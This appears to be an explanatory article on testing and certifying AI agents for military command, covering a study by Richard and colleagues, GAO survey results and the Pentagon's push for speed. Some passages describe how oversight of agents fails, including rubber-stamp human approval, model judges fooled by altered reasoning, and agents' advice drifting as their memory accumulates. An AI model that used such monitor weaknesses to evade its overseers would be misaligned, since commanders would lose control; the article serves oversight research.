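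Human supervision weakens as the agent gets faster. An officer has six minutes to review each proposal if the unit-assignment system makes ten an hour, but only 30 seconds if it makes 120. Officers may also approve nearly everything, either because the system is usually right or because approving has become routine, and the approval rate alone doesn't show which. The researchers want armed forces to record when operators reject a proposal and why. Testers could also plant wrong proposals among the genuine ones and count how many the officer catches.

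Richard and colleagues identify this problem but do not assess methods for solving it. Such methods require experiments with human subjects, which their 240 practices do not cover. An officer's trust can also be called well placed only if someone has measured the system's performance, and an unstable system has no consistent performance to measure. Leaving out these methods is a large omission for a study of decision support, where the person is supposed to be the safeguard. The researchers acknowledge the omission and conclude that promises of human oversight currently rest on an operator's presence, without evidence that the operator exercises any control.

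The rest of the study is also limited because the researchers ran no tests. They inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and of testing methods, most of which predate military agents. Classified programmes may have solutions that the public documents do not mention. The researchers also drew on a dozen interviews with testers, developers and policy specialists, but they chose the participants through personal contacts.

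One could also object that human staffs violate most of the same assumptions. Two staffs given the same problem will produce different plans, officers remember earlier events, and nobody can list everything an officer might propose. Armies still trust them because of their training, shared procedures and supervised experience. Certification task by task would treat a machine similarly. The comparison is limited because copies of one agent can make the same error in every headquarters at once, whereas officers differ from each other. Still, it suggests that some variation in an agent's advice is no reason to reject the agent, provided that testers know how large the variation is.

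### Claims that testers can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims such as "this agent is reliable in command and control". They think narrower claims could be supported if the methods behind them mature.

Testers could limit the claim to a defined role and setting. For the unit-assignment system, the claim might cover proposals about supply and maintenance units within one division, and exclude combat units. Developers of self-driving cars similarly declare the roads, speeds and weather a car is designed for, then test samples from that range. The researchers point out that a battlefield is harder to describe in advance than a road, and the enemy is trying to change it.

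A claim can concern the steps an agent takes as well as its final answer. An agent might recommend the right route for a convoy after consulting an outdated map that happened to be correct for that road. Testers will find this error only if they check each step. Developers increasingly use another language model to judge these steps. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised such judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. They recommend using model judges to explore results and to decide what people should look at first, but not to certify a system.

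A separate checker can enforce some rules when the agent's output becomes an action. It could refuse any order that moves a screening unit without the commander's approval, much as Arkin's governor blocks an attack. The claim would then be that the agent cannot take this action without permission, whatever its reasoning. Such a rule has to be precise. "Do not expose the main force" is closer to what the commander wants, but a checker could not apply it without a definition of exposure.

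The remaining claim is that the agent's variation from run to run stays within measured limits. Suppose testers give the agent the same problem 50 times, restoring its memory to the same saved state before each run. It recommends the northern route 40 times and the southern route 10 times. After the agent has been in service for a month, they repeat the test with the memory it has by then. If it now recommends the northern route 37 times, chance could easily explain the difference. If it recommends that route only 25 times, the agent's behaviour has almost certainly changed, because a difference that large would arise by chance in only about 2 of 1,000 comparisons.

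The testers then have to find out why the agent's advice changed. They could run a frozen copy of the agent, with the memory it had at certification, on the same problem. If the copy still prefers the northern route 80 per cent of the time, something in the new memory caused the change. The testers could then remove items from that memory one at a time to find the cause. It might be a report that the northern bridge is damaged, which would justify the new advice, or it might be a week-old guess by the agent itself, which would not.

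The comparison is possible only after the agent has been in service for a while, so approval cannot be a single decision. Richard and colleagues propose that approvals expire under stated conditions and that a named authority take responsibility for any remaining uncertainty. For example, an approval could lapse after 60 days, or as soon as a monthly comparison showed an unexplained change. The idea comes from fields such as aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, where regulators already deal with products that change in service. Many of the technical methods they discuss have appeared only in preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command.

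### Ten projects out of 378

Much of the testing in American programmes is secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell how far the programmes follow such advice. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, gives a partial view. Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. GAO surveyed ten of them, including automatic target recognition and AI agents.

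The auditors asked about the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, the tenets stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets were not binding, though the people building AI tools understood that they were important. Most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps to apply them.

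Six of the ten respondents said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The first of these answers may be the least alarming, although it sounds the most. A team that has tested its system properly should have found some risks, and the four projects that did not report any may have looked less carefully. The answers about monitoring are a clearer warning, because a team that plans for monitoring late may have no recording equipment for it. However, some projects were at an early stage, and a plan may exist even if the official did not know about it.

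The sample is also small, and GAO selected it rather than drawing it at random. Six out of ten in a random sample would be consistent with anything from 26 to 88 per cent of all projects, but even that range does not apply to the other 368 projects here. The answers came from the projects' own staff and show what they knew about their projects' rules and plans, not how often any weapon fails. KJZZ counts ten officials, while ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* counts ten components, meaning military services or agencies. Both could be right if one official answered for each component.

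GAO's findings about the central office are firmer because they come from counts of posts and tasks. Three of the ten posts in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division were filled in February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026. A council where the services discuss these problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials from four components said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had in that period.

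The three people help others interpret the guidance and were never meant to test the 378 systems themselves. The shortage matters most to teams without specialists of their own. Six of the ten components said sharing tools and good practices would help them apply the tenets. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing, although officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation.

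### The argument over speed

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy makes speed a priority. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes seven "pace-setting projects" in the strategy. One of them, GenAI.mil, has already given the department's staff generative AI tools. The strategy also calls for the newest commercial models to be available to the department within 30 days of their public release.

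Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the reasons in a speech that month, saying that staffing and committee cycles took months and years, and that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "the impacts of imperfect alignment". This argument is stronger when the enemy adapts. If the other side discovers that netting defeats a munition, the munition will keep failing in the field while the corrected software is being tested.

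In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to 46 people, about half of its previous staff. He said that an internal review had found redundant functions and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The directive makes the office responsible for judging whether the weapons it oversees have been tested rigorously and realistically. Even if some of its functions were redundant, the office now has fewer people to examine programmes that are supposed to move faster.

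Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote in September 2026 that recent events had made them more concerned about agencies putting rapid adoption of AI ahead of effective governance. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology sees no conflict between the two goals. He told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI, because testing teaches operators a system's strengths and limits. His view is consistent with Pentagon policy, in which the stated purpose of responsible AI is to speed up adoption.

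Delaying new software for testing can lead to deaths. In an invented example, an army's recognition software picks the wrong vehicle in 4 per cent of engagements, and a new version does so in 2 per cent. With ten engagements a day, a 90-day test would mean 900 more engagements with the old version and about 18 wrong attacks that the new one would have avoided. But if there is a 20 per cent chance that the new version has a hidden fault which raises its error rate to 20 per cent, its expected error rate is 5.6 per cent, and the army would do better to keep the old version.

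If the army runs 50 realistic trials and rejects the new version after five or more errors, it will catch the faulty version 98 per cent of the time and reject a good one about 3 times in 1,000. At ten trials a day, the test takes five days, so testing for large, common faults causes little delay.

They do conflict when a fault is rare or an enemy has to trigger it. A language model can produce the 2,995 answers needed to test a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 in an afternoon, but three human judges, at ten minutes per answer, would need about 21 working days to assess them. That is nearly all the working days in a month, which would leave no time to test a corrected version. The model's developer may not have done this testing either. Richard and colleagues point to failures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in their own evaluation programmes in July 2026, and describe testing practice for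 such models as still largely ad hoc.

More judges would shorten the assessment, but some faults take time to develop. If an agent starts giving bad advice only after accumulating two months of memory, testers would not find the fault in 30 days of ordinary use, however many copies they ran. They could load the agent with memories recorded during earlier exercises, but would then have to show that those memories resemble the ones it will form in a war.
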